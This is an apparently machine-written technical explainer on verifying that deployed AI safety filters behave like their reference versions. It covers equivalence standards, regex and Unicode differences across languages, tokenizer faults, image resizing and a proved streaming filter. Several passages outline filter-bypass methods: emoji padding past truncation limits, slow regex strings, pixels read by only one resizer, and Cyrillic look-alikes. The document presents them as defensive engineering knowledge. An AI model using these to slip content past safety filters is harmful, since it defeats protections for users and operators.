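# Verifying that a deployed safety filter behaves like its reference specification

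## Safety filters, references and what counts as the same behaviour

A safety filter, also commonly called a guardrail, is a component that reads text, images or a model's internal activity and decides whether to allow, block or flag it. A company that runs a chatbot may use one filter to check what the user typed before it reaches the model, and another to check the reply before the user sees it.

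Most filters exist in at least two forms. Developers first design and evaluate a prototype, often in Python, or a model at full numerical precision on a research machine. Engineers then build the deployed version, which handles real requests, and they may rewrite the code in a faster language, compress the model, or move it to different chips on a shared server. The reference is the form whose behaviour counts as correct. Evaluation results usually come from the reference, so the public can learn from them only to the extent that the deployed version behaves the same way, and "the same way" can mean several different things.

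### One message through a filter

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a process on Linux?". Software first cleans up the text. It may replace look-alike characters with a standard form, strip invisible ones and cut the message at a maximum length. Many filters then wrap the message in a prompt template, a fixed text that tells a model what to look for. A tokenizer splits the result into tokens, the word fragments that a language model handles as integers. The model produces a score, say 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more dangerous. The filter blocks any message that scores at or above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the verdict is "allow" and the surrounding program forwards the message. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, here 0.19.

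A deployed filter can therefore behave differently from its reference even when both use the same model. If the deployed clean-up step drops a character that the reference keeps, the model receives different tokens and may well return a different score.

Not every filter has all these stages. The simplest ones are fixed rules, such as lists of banned phrases and patterns for credit card numbers, which have no model and usually no score. A classifier is a model trained to output a score, often one per category of harm. Some filters use a language model that writes its verdict in words, which separate code then has to extract. A probe is a small function, often little more than a weighted sum, that computes a score from another model's activations (the numbers that model's layers compute while it processes the message). The reference for a probe therefore has to specify that model too.

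When a filter gives its verdict in words, the software around it needs a default for replies that lack the expected words. Two filters in any-guardrail, a software library from Mozilla.ai, have opposite defaults. According to the library's page on *Llama Guard*, a filter model from Meta, each call places the conversation in a template listing 14 hazard categories, and the model generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes. The library blocks the message if the generated text contains "unsafe" and allows it otherwise, so by that rule an empty or garbled reply lets the message through. According to the page on *gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI's model, the operator supplies a written policy, and the library appends an instruction to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" and blocks the message if it finds neither. Anyone who reimplements one of these filters has to copy its default as well as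 the model. Neither filter returns a score, so an engineer can measure the margin only by extracting the probabilities that the model assigned to the verdict words.

### What can serve as the reference

The written policy is an incomplete reference, even though the filter exists to enforce it, because it leaves some cases undecided. For example, a policy that forbids instructions for using weapons does not settle whether a museum visitor may ask how soldiers loaded a musket. Two careful reviewers can both read the policy correctly and still disagree about that.

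Engineers outside content moderation have met the same difficulty. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight parameters. They point out that nobody can specify the expected output of such a model for a given input, but they can specify statistical requirements, such as a limit on the average error. Similarly, a moderation policy supports claims about how often reviewers agree with the filter, but settles only the clearer individual cases.

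A prototype returns an answer for every string, including ones its designers didn't anticipate, so it can serve as an oracle, the source of correct answers in a test. But its bugs also become part of the standard. If the prototype blocks a photography question because it contains the word "shoot", a deployed version that allows the question deviates from the reference, even if allowing it is sensible. A team that wants different behaviour should fix the prototype first, then make the same fix in the deployed version.

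When the prototype contains a learned model, the reference has to be that model with stated weights, tokenizer, template, number format and decoding settings, and possibly stated software libraries and chip. The model's name alone isn't enough. For example, OpenAI's filter model comes in sizes of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and giving both the same policy document produces two different filters.

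### Grades of sameness

Write r(x) for the reference's score on a message x, d(x) for the deployed version's score, and t for the threshold.

The strictest standard is that r(x) and d(x) must be identical to the last bit on every input. Anything computed from the score then matches too, at any threshold, and every result obtained on the reference holds for the deployed filter without being rerun. Checking takes no judgement, because any mismatch is a defect to trace. This standard suits fixed rules and models that move between machines meant to do the same arithmetic, but not compressed models, because compression changes the numbers on purpose.

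The next criterion is agreement within a tolerance ε, meaning |r(x) − d(x)| ≤ ε for every input. The verdict can then change only where the reference score is within ε of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, the verdict can't change for the Linux question, which scores 0.31, but it can for a message that scores 0.495. A team can use this to bound how many verdicts differ. If 0.2% of its traffic scores between 0.49 and 0.51 on the reference, at most that share can receive a different verdict. A tolerance suits filters whose scores have other uses, for instance where operators adjust the threshold or sort a review queue by score.

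Two versions of a filter give identical verdicts if their scores fall on the same side of the threshold for every input. An input on which the verdicts differ is a flip, and the share of inputs that flip is the flip rate, also called churn. Requiring identical verdicts is usually looser in practice than requiring scores to agree within a tolerance, but neither requirement implies the other. Scores that are all off by 0.2 preserve every verdict if the margins are wide enough, whereas a difference of 0.001 can flip a message right at the threshold. Identical verdicts are the right requirement when the filter outputs only the verdict, but the guarantee holds only for the current threshold. The requirement is also very hard to meet on all possible inputs for a learned model with altered arithmetic, so teams more often promise a flip rate below a limit they declare in advance.

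The loosest grade is equal error rates, meaning that the deployed version misses the same share of harmful messages as the reference and blocks the same share of harmless ones. These rates are averages over a particular population of messages, so the two versions can still disagree on any given message. Measuring them requires labels showing which messages are harmful, whereas the stricter checks need only the reference and can run on unlimited unlabelled text. Equal error rates are a reasonable requirement when the deployed version is really a new filter, such as a smaller model trained to do the old one's job, and nobody depends on the old filter's individual verdicts.

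A one-sided standard, separate from these grades, requires the deployed filter to block every message the reference blocks but lets it block others too. If the deployed score d(x) is always within ε of the reference score r(x), lowering the deployed threshold from t to t − ε meets this standard. Any message the reference blocks has r(x) ≥ t, so d(x) ≥ t − ε, and the deployed filter blocks it too. The drawback is that the deployed filter may also block messages with a reference score between t − 2ε and t, which the reference allows.

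A filter that blocks everything satisfies the one-sided demand, so the demand also needs a limit on extra blocks. It makes most sense where a wrong block does little harm, for example where blocked messages go on to a slower and better filter. In front of a service for people in crisis, a wrong block can do as much harm as a wrong pass, so a demand that guards only against wrong passes is unsuitable.

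### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Equal error rates permit a surprising amount of disagreement. In the invented example below, five of the ten messages deserve a block.

| | Message | Right verdict | Reference | Deployed | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I build a pipe bomb? | block | block | block | |
| 2 | Write a threat to send to my neighbour | block | block | allow | yes |
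| 3 | Help me get into my ex's email | block | allow | block | yes |
| 4 | Make a fake invoice to cheat a client | block | block | block | |
| 5 | Find out where this stranger lives | block | block | block | |
| 6 | How do I shoot a portrait at night? | allow | block | allow | yes |
| 7 | How much ibuprofen can an adult take? | allow | allow | block | yes |
| 8 | Give me a recipe for lentil soup | allow | allow | allow | |
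| 9 | When did the First World War end? | allow | allow | allow | |
| 10 | Translate this letter into French | allow | allow | allow | |

The two filters each classify eight of ten messages correctly, missing one harmful message and blocking one harmless one. They have the same false-negative and false-positive rates, but they disagree on four messages because they make their errors on different ones.

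Let b be the number of messages that only the reference gets right, c the number that only the deployed version gets right, and n the total. Accuracy changes by (c − b)/n, while the flip rate is (b + c)/n. In the table b and c are both 2, so accuracy doesn't change but the flip rate is 40%. With two possible verdicts, every flip means that exactly one of the filters is wrong, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. The table reaches this maximum because each filter has a 20% error rate. Two filters that are each wrong 1% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of messages, but for a service with ten million messages a day that could still mean 200,000 flips.

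The flip rate must also be at least as large as the gap in accuracy. In Mozilla.ai's published measurements, *Llama Guard* has an F1 score (a single number that combines misses and false alarms) of 0.841 on a moderation test set from OpenAI, and *gpt-oss-safeguard* has 0.825. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, their false alarm rates are 12.6% and 43.9%. If both measurements used the same prompts, the filters disagree on at least 31% of them. Neither model is offered as a copy of the other, but a team that compared only their F1 scores would have missed this difference.

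When the averages stay the same, whether flips matter depends on who sends the messages. A few exchanged errors may be tolerable in ordinary traffic. But an attacker doesn't choose messages at random, and can find and reuse one that the reference blocks but the deployed filter reliably allows, like message 2.

### Conformance and quality

Message 6 is a flip where the deployed version is right. An equivalence test should still report it, because the test measures conformance, meaning agreement with the reference. Assessing the quality of the verdicts requires other evidence.

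People most easily confuse quality faults with equivalence faults when a filter performs differently across languages. If a reference filter catches 95% of harmful messages in English and 70% in Swahili, and the deployed version gives the same verdict on every message in both languages, the filter has a quality fault, perhaps a serious one, but no equivalence fault. If the reference caught 95% in both languages and the deployed version caught only 70% in Swahili, that would be an equivalence fault, and a test on English text alone would not find it.

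Differences of the first sort do occur, but not always in the expected direction. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of chat models on harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten responses to each prompt. They measured the models' own refusals, not separate filters. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

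In the experiment, a larger share of prompts drew a mixture of safe and unsafe answers over the ten attempts when the language had little training data. It seems plausible that filters behave similarly, but the experiment did not test this. If they do, more messages in those languages have thin margins, and the same small numerical discrepancy would flip more verdicts in Swahili than in English. Equivalence tests would then need their own Swahili sample, even when they aren't meant to assess quality.

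### Exact and approximate replication in aviation

Aircraft makers also work with two forms of a model, because they train a network on a workstation and run it in flight on a small certified processor. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly drafting guidance for this, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives the guidance's main objective for implementation as "semantics preservation" of the trained model on the final hardware, a phrase that doesn't specify how much the numbers may change.

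EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, lets the applicant decide how far a deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Under the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the applicant states these tolerances and lists the properties that must be preserved. The applicant then verifies that no conversion or optimisation has harmed those properties, and assesses differences between the training and target platforms, such as their mathematical libraries. If an optimisation does change the model's behaviour, the applicant returns to the learning process to verify it, which for a safety filter amounts to creating a new reference.

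Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA draw a sharper line between exact and approximate replication, which they offer as their interpretation of the draft. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "bit-accurate" replication, in which the two models' outputs are equal on every test input, with agreement inside an error margin. The engineers derive the margin from the requirements. In an earlier version of the helicopter weight estimator, the average error had to stay at or below 0.07, and the trained model achieved 0.053. The deployed model's average error cannot exceed the trained model's plus the largest difference between the two models' outputs, so the requirement is met if that difference is at most 0.017. The same calculation for seven other measures of error gave margins as small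 as 0.008.

On 4,288 test samples, the version on the aircraft processor, which used 32-bit numbers, differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007 and passed. A 16-bit floating-point version on a server differed by up to 0.003 and also passed. Versions in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits) and in 12-bit integers differed by about 0.02 and failed.

Valot and colleagues' method carries over to filters, but it protects overall accuracy rather than individual verdicts. For classifiers, they work out how far the scores may shift before accuracy drops below the required minimum. Any number of verdicts can flip as long as accuracy holds. A team that cares about individual verdicts would have to derive its margin from how far the scores are from the threshold. Valot and colleagues also concede that agreement on a test set is not a proof, and that the test set may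 be the wrong sample for checking an implementation.

In the 2026 paper on the weight estimator, Valot and colleagues required the deployed model to replicate the trained model exactly. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format reproduced the trained model's output on every test input. The ninth failed because its compiler used an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding step. A compiler setting that forbids the instruction restored the match. Because the outputs matched exactly, the engineers could apply the trained model's accuracy results to the deployed model without measuring them again. But this was a small network on simple processors. EASA notes that graphics processors, the usual hardware for large models, can behave non-deterministically in ways that existing guidance does not cover.

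None of this is settled regulation. The concept paper's foreword describes its objectives as usable but not definitive. The formal process began with EASA's first proposed amendment, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates it to 10 November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would add the general framework to the rules for particular aviation domains.

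The joint standard is running late. In August 2025 its committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the responsible working group, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to the slides, the first issue will cover only supervised models that do not keep learning in service, and will exclude functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

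## Rules and text handling rewritten in another programming language

A team that moves a filter from a Python prototype to a JavaScript or Rust web service has to rewrite the filter's fixed rules and the code that prepares each message for the model. The rewrite can match the original line for line and still behave differently, because some symbols mean different things in the two languages.

These faults can do more damage than the tiny numerical differences from new chips, which mostly change decisions on messages that score close to the threshold. If a rule silently stops matching or a model receives the wrong tokens, the decision can change however far the message's score is from the threshold.

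### One pattern, two meanings

Many filters use regular expressions, short patterns that describe sets of strings. The rules below are legal in both Python 3 and JavaScript. In these examples, the filter blocks a message if the rule matches anywhere in it. Both languages use their default settings, except in the last row, where matching ignores case.

| Rule | Message | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
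| `\bsex\b` | Where can I find a sexólogo? | allow | block |
| `\bбомба\b` | Где бомба? | block | allow |
| `\d{16}` | a card number in Arabic-Indic digits | block | allow |
| `make.*bomb` | "make" and "bomb" with a Unicode line separator between them | block | allow |
| `kill` | "Kill" spelled with the Kelvin sign instead of a K | block | allow |

The first two rows differ because of `\b`, which matches a word boundary, a position with a word character on exactly one side. According to the documentation for Python's regular-expression module, *re*, word characters include the letters and digits of every script. MDN's *Character class escape*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, limits them in JavaScript to unaccented Latin letters, the digits 0 to 9 and the underscore. JavaScript therefore treats the "ó" in "sexólogo" (Spanish for sexologist) as a non-word character, like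 a comma, and the rule matches "sex" as a whole word.

In Russian, the fault causes missed matches instead. JavaScript doesn't count Cyrillic letters as word characters, so it registers no word boundary between a space and the first letter of "бомба" ("bomb"). A Russian blocklist ported this way would load without an error and then match nothing in ordinary Russian text. The same fault can occur between versions of one language. RexEgg's *Regex Boundaries and Delimiters* lists Python 2.7 as behaving like JavaScript here and Python 3 as behaving differently.

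The digit class `\d` differs between languages in the same way. The dot matches any character except a line break, but languages define line breaks differently. According to Regular-Expressions.info, most scripting languages exclude only the newline, whereas JavaScript also excludes the carriage return and two Unicode separators. Without the `u` flag, JavaScript's dot also matches one 16-bit unit instead of a whole character, so the pattern `..` matches a single emoji in the example on MDN's *Wildcard* page.

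Python and JavaScript differ more subtly when a pattern ignores case. In Python, `[a-z]` then also matches the Kelvin sign, the long s (ſ), and the Turkish dotted capital İ and dotless ı. According to MDN's *RegExp.prototype.ignoreCase*, JavaScript matches the Kelvin sign and the long s only with the `u` flag. The flag doesn't add the Turkish letters, so a port that sets it behaves more like Python but not identically.

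Python's ASCII flag restricts `\w`, `\b`, `\d` and case-insensitive matching to the 128 ASCII characters. Using it removes most of the differences in the table, but not the one about the dot. It also changes the reference and makes the Russian rule useless in both languages.

### How often a moved pattern changes

*Why Aren't Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?* (Davis, Michael and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019) measured how common such differences are in real software. The researchers collected 537,806 distinct regular expressions from 193,524 projects in JavaScript, Java, PHP, Python, Ruby, Go, Perl and Rust. They used five existing programs to generate test strings, with a median of 2,410 per expression, and ran each expression on its strings in every language that accepted it. About three quarters of the expressions were valid in all eight languages.

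Of the patterns tested, 82,582 (15.4%) behaved differently across languages. For 8.1% of the patterns, a string matched in one language but not in another, which would flip a filter's verdict. For 4.2%, the languages agreed that there was a match but not on which part of the string it covered. This wouldn't change a verdict, but it would matter to a filter that blanks out card numbers and forwards the rest. For 7.5%, only the capture groups differed, which are the pieces of a match that a pattern saves for later use. Some patterns showed more than one kind of difference. These figures count a difference between any two of the eight languages, so moving from one language to another affects fewer patterns.

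Many differences came from notation that one language lacks. In Python, `\A` and `\Z` mark the start and end of the text. In JavaScript they match the plain letters A and Z, and 31 of the JavaScript packages in the sample contained a pattern with this mistake. Other notation exists in every language but differs in meaning. The symbol `^` marks the start of the text in seven of the languages, but the start of any line in Ruby. A rule for messages that begin with a certain phrase would therefore fire much more often if ported to Ruby.

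More than half of the unusual behaviours were missing from the relevant language's documentation, and Davis and colleagues concluded that developers can only learn them by testing. The matching engines also had bugs. In the engine behind Chrome and Node.js, the result of one complicated pattern depended on the order in which it received its inputs.

The 8.1% figure could be too high for safety filters, because a blocklist of plain words uses few of the unusual constructs that caused trouble in the study. It could also be too low, because none of the listed causes concerns accented or non-Latin letters, which suggests that the test strings were mostly plain ASCII. If so, the Russian rule above would have passed the study's tests.

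About 10% of the patterns also differed in their worst-case running time. Go and Rust use a matching method whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text, while JavaScript, Java, Python and Ruby use one that can take exponentially long on some strings. PHP and Perl limit the number of steps and return an error when a match exceeds the limit. These differences can affect a filter's verdicts as well as its speed, because the surrounding program must handle messages whose checks never finished. If it forwards them, an attacker can use a slow string to bypass the filter.

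Developers mostly don't expect any of this. In a survey of 158 professionals by the same researchers, 94% said they reuse regular expressions, and 47% said they design them the same way whatever the language. Only 34 of the 158 were confident that they had never reused one in a different language.

### Accents, capitals and length

Filters that avoid regular expressions still have to compare strings, and Unicode often allows more than one way to encode the same text. Unicode assigns each character a number, called a code point. The letter "ó" has its own code point, but a plain "o" followed by a combining accent also produces it. Regular-Expressions.info gives the example of "àé", which looks like two letters but can take up four code points.

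Normalization converts such variants to one form. If the reference normalizes and the port doesn't, a blocklist entry stored with the single-character "ó" catches both spellings in the reference but only one in the port. Normalization can also create a match. When the accent in "sexólogo" is a separate character, a plain "o" follows "sex", and the JavaScript rule from the table allows the word. If normalization first combines the "o" and the accent, the rule blocks the word.

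Case folding removes the difference between capital and small letters before text is compared. According to MDN, full case folding turns the German "ß" into "ss", while simple case folding leaves it unchanged because it always maps one character to one character. In a Python prototype, `casefold()` turns both "Scheiße" and "SCHEISSE", a mild German swear word, into "scheisse". If a JavaScript port uses `toLowerCase()`, as most programmers would, the first spelling keeps its "ß" and no longer matches an entry stored as "scheisse".

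Most filters also truncate long messages, but programming languages measure length in at least three ways. Python counts code points, JavaScript counts code units (the 16-bit pieces in which it stores text), and the basic length functions in Rust and Go count bytes. The three counts are equal for plain English, so an English test set can't reveal the difference. However, *string length* (silverhammermba, 2023) reports that a single emoji of a family of four has 7 code points, 11 code units and 25 bytes.

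An attacker can exploit differences in how programming languages count text length. Suppose a filter reads only the first 11,000 units of a message, and an attacker sends 1,000 family emoji followed by a dangerous request. In Python the emoji take up 7,000 units, so the filter goes on to read the request. In JavaScript they take up all 11,000, so the filter never reaches the request. A version that counts bytes stops after 440 emoji. If the chatbot receives the whole message, it will read a request that the JavaScript and byte-counting filters never checked.

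Cutting text can also split a character. In *Why `.length` Is Wrong for Strings in JavaScript*, maryanmats shows that taking the first unit of an emoji in JavaScript returns half of a character, which isn't valid text on its own. The model's input then depends on how the next piece of software handles invalid text.

The order of the steps also matters. If the reference normalizes a message before cutting it, a port that cuts first will keep a different amount of a message full of combining accents, even if it implements each step correctly.

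### Tokenizers and prompt templates

If a filter uses a learned model, the deployed tokenizer must produce exactly the same tokens as the reference. Speed is still a strong reason for engineers to rewrite tokenizers. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes a fast tokenization service for coding agents, which resend a long transcript with every call. The service must return the same token IDs as a frozen reference tokenizer run on the full text.

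Most current tokenizers first split the text into pieces with a regular expression. Within each piece they apply byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring parts according to a fixed list of merges. A tokenizer therefore has every problem that regular expressions have, and tokenizing two strings joined together can also give different tokens from tokenizing each one separately. In Zhang and Cao's example, the Llama 3.1 tokenizer turns "pipeline" into one token but produces two tokens when given "pipe" and "line" separately.

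A rewrite can also differ from its reference because the two use different Unicode versions. Three components of TokTier classified characters as letters, digits and so on using tables from Unicode 15.0, while the reference used Unicode 16.0. The tables disagreed on about 9,700 code points. Sixty million synthetic checks missed this because the program that generated the test strings also used the older tables and could never produce the affected characters. Two hours of real web text revealed the mismatch. A team that writes a test generator and the code it tests from the same assumptions should expect that the generator can miss errors in the code.

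A tokenizer can produce a wrong token without changing the total number of tokens, so a check on length can miss the error. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) examines an earlier method that splits a long text into overlapping chunks, tokenizes them in parallel and joins the results where the token positions agree. Byte-pair encoding can divide the three bytes of a Chinese character between two tokens, and two overlapping chunks may divide the same character differently. The paper reports a document of 52,232 characters in which the joined result had the right number of tokens but exactly one was wrong.

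Zhang and Cao found a bug that even comparing every token can miss. A widely used Rust tokenizer produced wrong tokens for some inputs, but only if it had already processed the first part of the same text, and that part was at least 4,096 characters long. Tests that started a fresh process each time all passed, but when the engineers replayed realistic conversations, 39 of 40 sampled sessions failed. A filter that rereads a growing conversation after every turn uses its tokenizer in the same way.

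The tokenizer may also be missing altogether. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical text classifier whose tokenizer files were lost in packaging. The software loaded without an error, but with a vocabulary of only five tokens. The model could no longer read its input, so its predictions reflected only how common each category is in general. It still returned well-formed probabilities, and the same ones every time. The paper recommends checking two things at start-up, the size of the vocabulary and the share of unknown tokens in a fixed test sentence. These checks take almost no time and would have caught the fault at once. *TokEval* (2026) points out that even a correct tokenizer may normalize Unicode, replace unknown characters or alter spaces, so turning tokens back into text doesn't have to reproduce the message. The right comparison is with the reference tokenizer's output.

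A missing space or line break between the prompt template and the user's message can merge or split tokens where the two meet, as with "pipe" and "line". The same can happen if a port tokenizes the template once, stores the result and appends each message's tokens. Templates also contain special markers, such as one for the start of the user's turn, and the reference tokenizer gives each marker its own token. If a port treats a marker as ordinary characters, the model receives several unrelated tokens and loses the signal about who is speaking.

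Templates also interact with length limits. If the reference shortens the message and then wraps it in the template, but the port wraps first and then cuts the end, the port drops the template's last instruction on long messages. For *gpt-oss-safeguard* in Mozilla.ai's library, that instruction is the request for a verdict word, so the library's default could block harmless long messages.

### Images

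An image filter has to decode a file and shrink the picture to the size its model expects. *SysNoise* (2023) found that common libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different colours, because some use a faster approximation of one mathematical step. These errors are small, but resizing can produce much larger ones.

To shrink a picture well, software has to average over all the pixels that each new pixel replaces. If it skips some, fine detail can vanish or turn into false patterns. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) compared how libraries do this. Pillow, the usual choice in Python prototypes, widens its averaging window as the picture shrinks. OpenCV, which many production systems use, keeps the window a fixed size for its cubic and Lanczos methods, although its "area" method averages over whole areas. The two libraries' "bicubic" methods therefore shrink pictures differently.

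When a picture shrinks to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. A fixed cubic window uses only 16 of them, so three quarters of the original pixels don't affect the result. Someone who knows this could place content in pixels that only one of the two versions uses.

*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) reports an extreme case in which a specially made six-by-six-pixel image, resized with the simplest method (copying the nearest pixel), came out entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. Ordinary photographs may look nearly the same in both, but according to the paper the difference can still make a model less robust. The safest course is to ship the reference's own library, or to record the exact function, settings and version as part of the reference.

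### A streaming filter built twice from one policy

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, avoids most of the trouble with regular expressions by not using the ones built into Python or TypeScript (JavaScript with type declarations). Frost's company, HEOSSI in Singapore, runs an assistant whose output passes through services written in each language. The services in both languages stream the reply, so the user receives it in chunks while the model is still writing.

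A filter can't take back a chunk that the user has already seen, so it has to withhold the chunk that completes a forbidden pattern. Two filters that find the same patterns in finished texts can still differ if one detects a pattern only after releasing the chunk that completes it. Frost therefore requires both filters to make the same decision before releasing each chunk.

The policy is an ordered list of what Frost calls families, each with a label and two patterns. The filter blocks once both patterns in a family have matched somewhere in the reply so far. If one chunk completes two families, the one listed first supplies the label. The stream ends after a block.

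Patterns may contain literal characters, character classes, the dot, `\b`, grouping, alternatives and repetition. Each has a single definition, independent of Python and JavaScript. Word characters are the unaccented Latin letters, the ten digits and the underscore. Case-insensitive matching applies only to the letters A to Z, the dot matches any character except a newline, and text is not normalized. More powerful constructs, such as backreferences, are not allowed.

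One JSON file holds the policy. A generator checks that every pattern in it obeys the grammar and writes the version that the TypeScript service uses, so nobody maintains two copies by hand. Each service runs its own implementation of the same matching method. The team can confirm that both run the same policy by checking the file's hash, a short value that changes if the contents do.

The reference is a deliberately simple oracle. After each new chunk, it searches the whole reply again from the first character. This is easy to understand, but the total work grows roughly with the square of the reply's length. The deployed matcher reads each character only once and, for each pattern, keeps a set of active states that record how far every possible partial match has progressed. Keeping only the last hundred characters or so wouldn't be enough, because a pattern like `open.*close` can match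 any amount of text between `open` and `close`.

### Matches that later text can undo

The hard part is handling `\b` at the end of a chunk. If the reply so far ends in the word "cat", the pattern `\bcat\b` matches, because the end of the text counts as a boundary. If the next chunk begins with "s", the word becomes "cats" and the pattern no longer matches. Frost calls such a match provisional. A match is stable once no further text can undo it.

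Frost illustrates this with a family of two patterns, `\bcolor\b` and `\bshape\b`. The reply arrives in four chunks, and "·" stands for a space.

| Chunk | Reply so far | color | shape | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| color | color | provisional match | no match | release |
| s· | colors· | no match | no match | release |
| color· | colors·color· | stable match | no match | release |
| shape | colors·color·shape | stable match | provisional match | withhold |

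After the first chunk, "color" matches only because the text ends there. The second chunk turns it into "colors", which no longer matches. In the third chunk, a space follows the word, so later text can't change whether it matches. The fourth chunk completes the family with "shape", so the filter withholds that chunk. The oracle makes the same four decisions.

It would be a mistake for the matcher to record "color" as found after the first chunk and never recheck it. Given the chunks "color", "s·" and "shape", it would then block the reply "colors shape", which the oracle allows. The opposite mistake would be to wait for the next character before counting any match. In the fourth step, that matcher would have released "shape" before the match could be confirmed or ruled out.

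The last row also shows a limit of the design. The filter allows "color shapes" if it arrives in one piece, but blocks it if it arrives as "color shape" and then "s", because the filter doesn't wait to see the next letter. The theorem guarantees only that the fast matcher and the oracle agree for any given division into chunks, not that every division gets the same verdict. Two services that receive the same reply in different chunks can therefore disagree without either having a bug, so Frost's claim that the way upstream software groups the text becomes irrelevant to the decision seems too strong.

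### The proof

Frost proves the agreement in two steps, both by induction. For each pattern, the matcher stores the set of active states, the last character, and a flag that records whether a stable match has occurred. The first step shows, character by character, that these three items are always enough to give the same answer for a single pattern as a fresh search of the whole text.

The claim holds for an empty text, since no partial match exists yet. Suppose it holds for some text and one more character arrives. Any match that uses this character either began earlier, in which case its progress is already among the active states, or begins at this character, and the matcher covers this case by adding the starting state each time. If a word boundary check depended on the next character, the new character determines whether the boundary is there. The matcher then follows the same transitions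 as a fresh search, so the updated set of active states is also correct.

To check whether the pattern matches now, the matcher copies its state and treats the current position as the end of the text. It sets the permanent flag only for matches that don't depend on the text ending there. Because the matcher works on a copy, a provisional match can affect the current decision without affecting later ones.

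The second induction is over chunks. Both the matcher and the oracle start with nothing blocked. Assume they have agreed on every earlier chunk. If they have already blocked, both stay blocked. Otherwise, by the first result, they agree on every pattern at the end of the new chunk. They combine the patterns into families by the same rule and check the families in the same order, so they reach the same decision. Both decide before releasing the chunk, so if they block, they withhold the same chunk.

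The proof covers every policy in the grammar, every text and every way of dividing a text into chunks. But it applies to the method as Frost describes it on paper. The Python or TypeScript code could still contain mistakes, so Frost also tested it.

### The test campaign and its limits

A generator produced 10,000 texts designed to be difficult, including exact matches, changes of case, near misses by one character, line breaks in awkward places, and Unicode characters that must not count as letters. Frost cut each text into chunks in ten random ways, which gave 100,000 cases. Frost also ran 37 hand-picked texts known to trigger the real policy, each one whole and then split in two at every possible position, which gave another 1,653 cases.

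After each chunk, the test compared the Python matcher, the TypeScript matcher and the oracle. Each hand-picked text also had to trigger its intended family. None of the 101,653 cases produced a mismatch. The real policy is secret, so Frost published a substitute and repeated the test on it with 345 hand-picked and 100,000 random cases, again without a mismatch.

These results are a little weaker as evidence than they look, since dividing one text ten ways does not give ten independent tests, and observing zero mismatches only sets an upper bound on the true mismatch rate. The oracle also appears to use the same kind of automaton as the fast matcher. If so, an error in translating a pattern into states could affect both equally and go unnoticed. The hand-picked texts offer some protection because their correct answers are known in advance.

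The fast matcher may not be worth having when text arrives in large chunks. On a reply of 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, it took 30.2 milliseconds, while rescanning with Python's built-in engine took 96.6. With chunks of 512 characters, the fast matcher took 29.4 milliseconds and rescanning took 12.4. A service that sends text in large chunks could rescan everything instead, and then it would have no second matcher to verify.

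For live use, Frost's software has a verification mode that runs the fast matcher and the oracle side by side. If they disagree, the filter blocks the chunk and logs the policy, the label and the chunk's position, but not the text. In this mode the filter meets the one-sided standard, since a chunk that the oracle would block can't get through even if the fast matcher misses it. Running both matchers removes the speed advantage, and the filter blocks a chunk unnecessarily whenever only the fast matcher flags it. An operator who loses confidence in the fast matcher can switch to the oracle alone.

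All of this evidence comes from one company. Frost founded HEOSSI and is its chief technology officer, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the results when the paper appeared. The policy has only four families, and Frost presents it as a backstop behind other safeguards. The filter will miss a paraphrase. It will also miss a forbidden word if one letter is replaced by a Cyrillic look-alike, because the grammar covers only ASCII and nothing normalizes the text first. The ASCII restriction makes the two versions agree so closely, but it would also make the approach a poor fit for the Russian blocklist. Adding Unicode letters, normalization or any new pattern construct would require redoing both the proof and the tests, and Frost says explicitly that results for the old grammar don't carry over to a new one.

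## Rounding, batching and hardware

A deployed filter can receive the same tokens as its reference, run the same weights, and still return a different score. Computers round after almost every arithmetic step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. That order varies with the chip, the software and the number of other people using the service at the time. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. However, some changes that look like serving settings also alter the model's input, and these can have large effects.

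### A sum of three numbers

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The fp32 format keeps 24 binary digits. Two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, keep 11 and 8, though bf16 can hold much larger numbers than fp16. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart.

Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1 in bf16. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 257, which is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, the nearest values bf16 can store. The standard rule for ties rounds 257 to 256, and adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two ones first, the total is 258, so the result depends on the order of addition. Chips usually keep running totals in fp32 and round to bf16 only when they store a result, so real errors are smaller than this one, but they arise in the same way.

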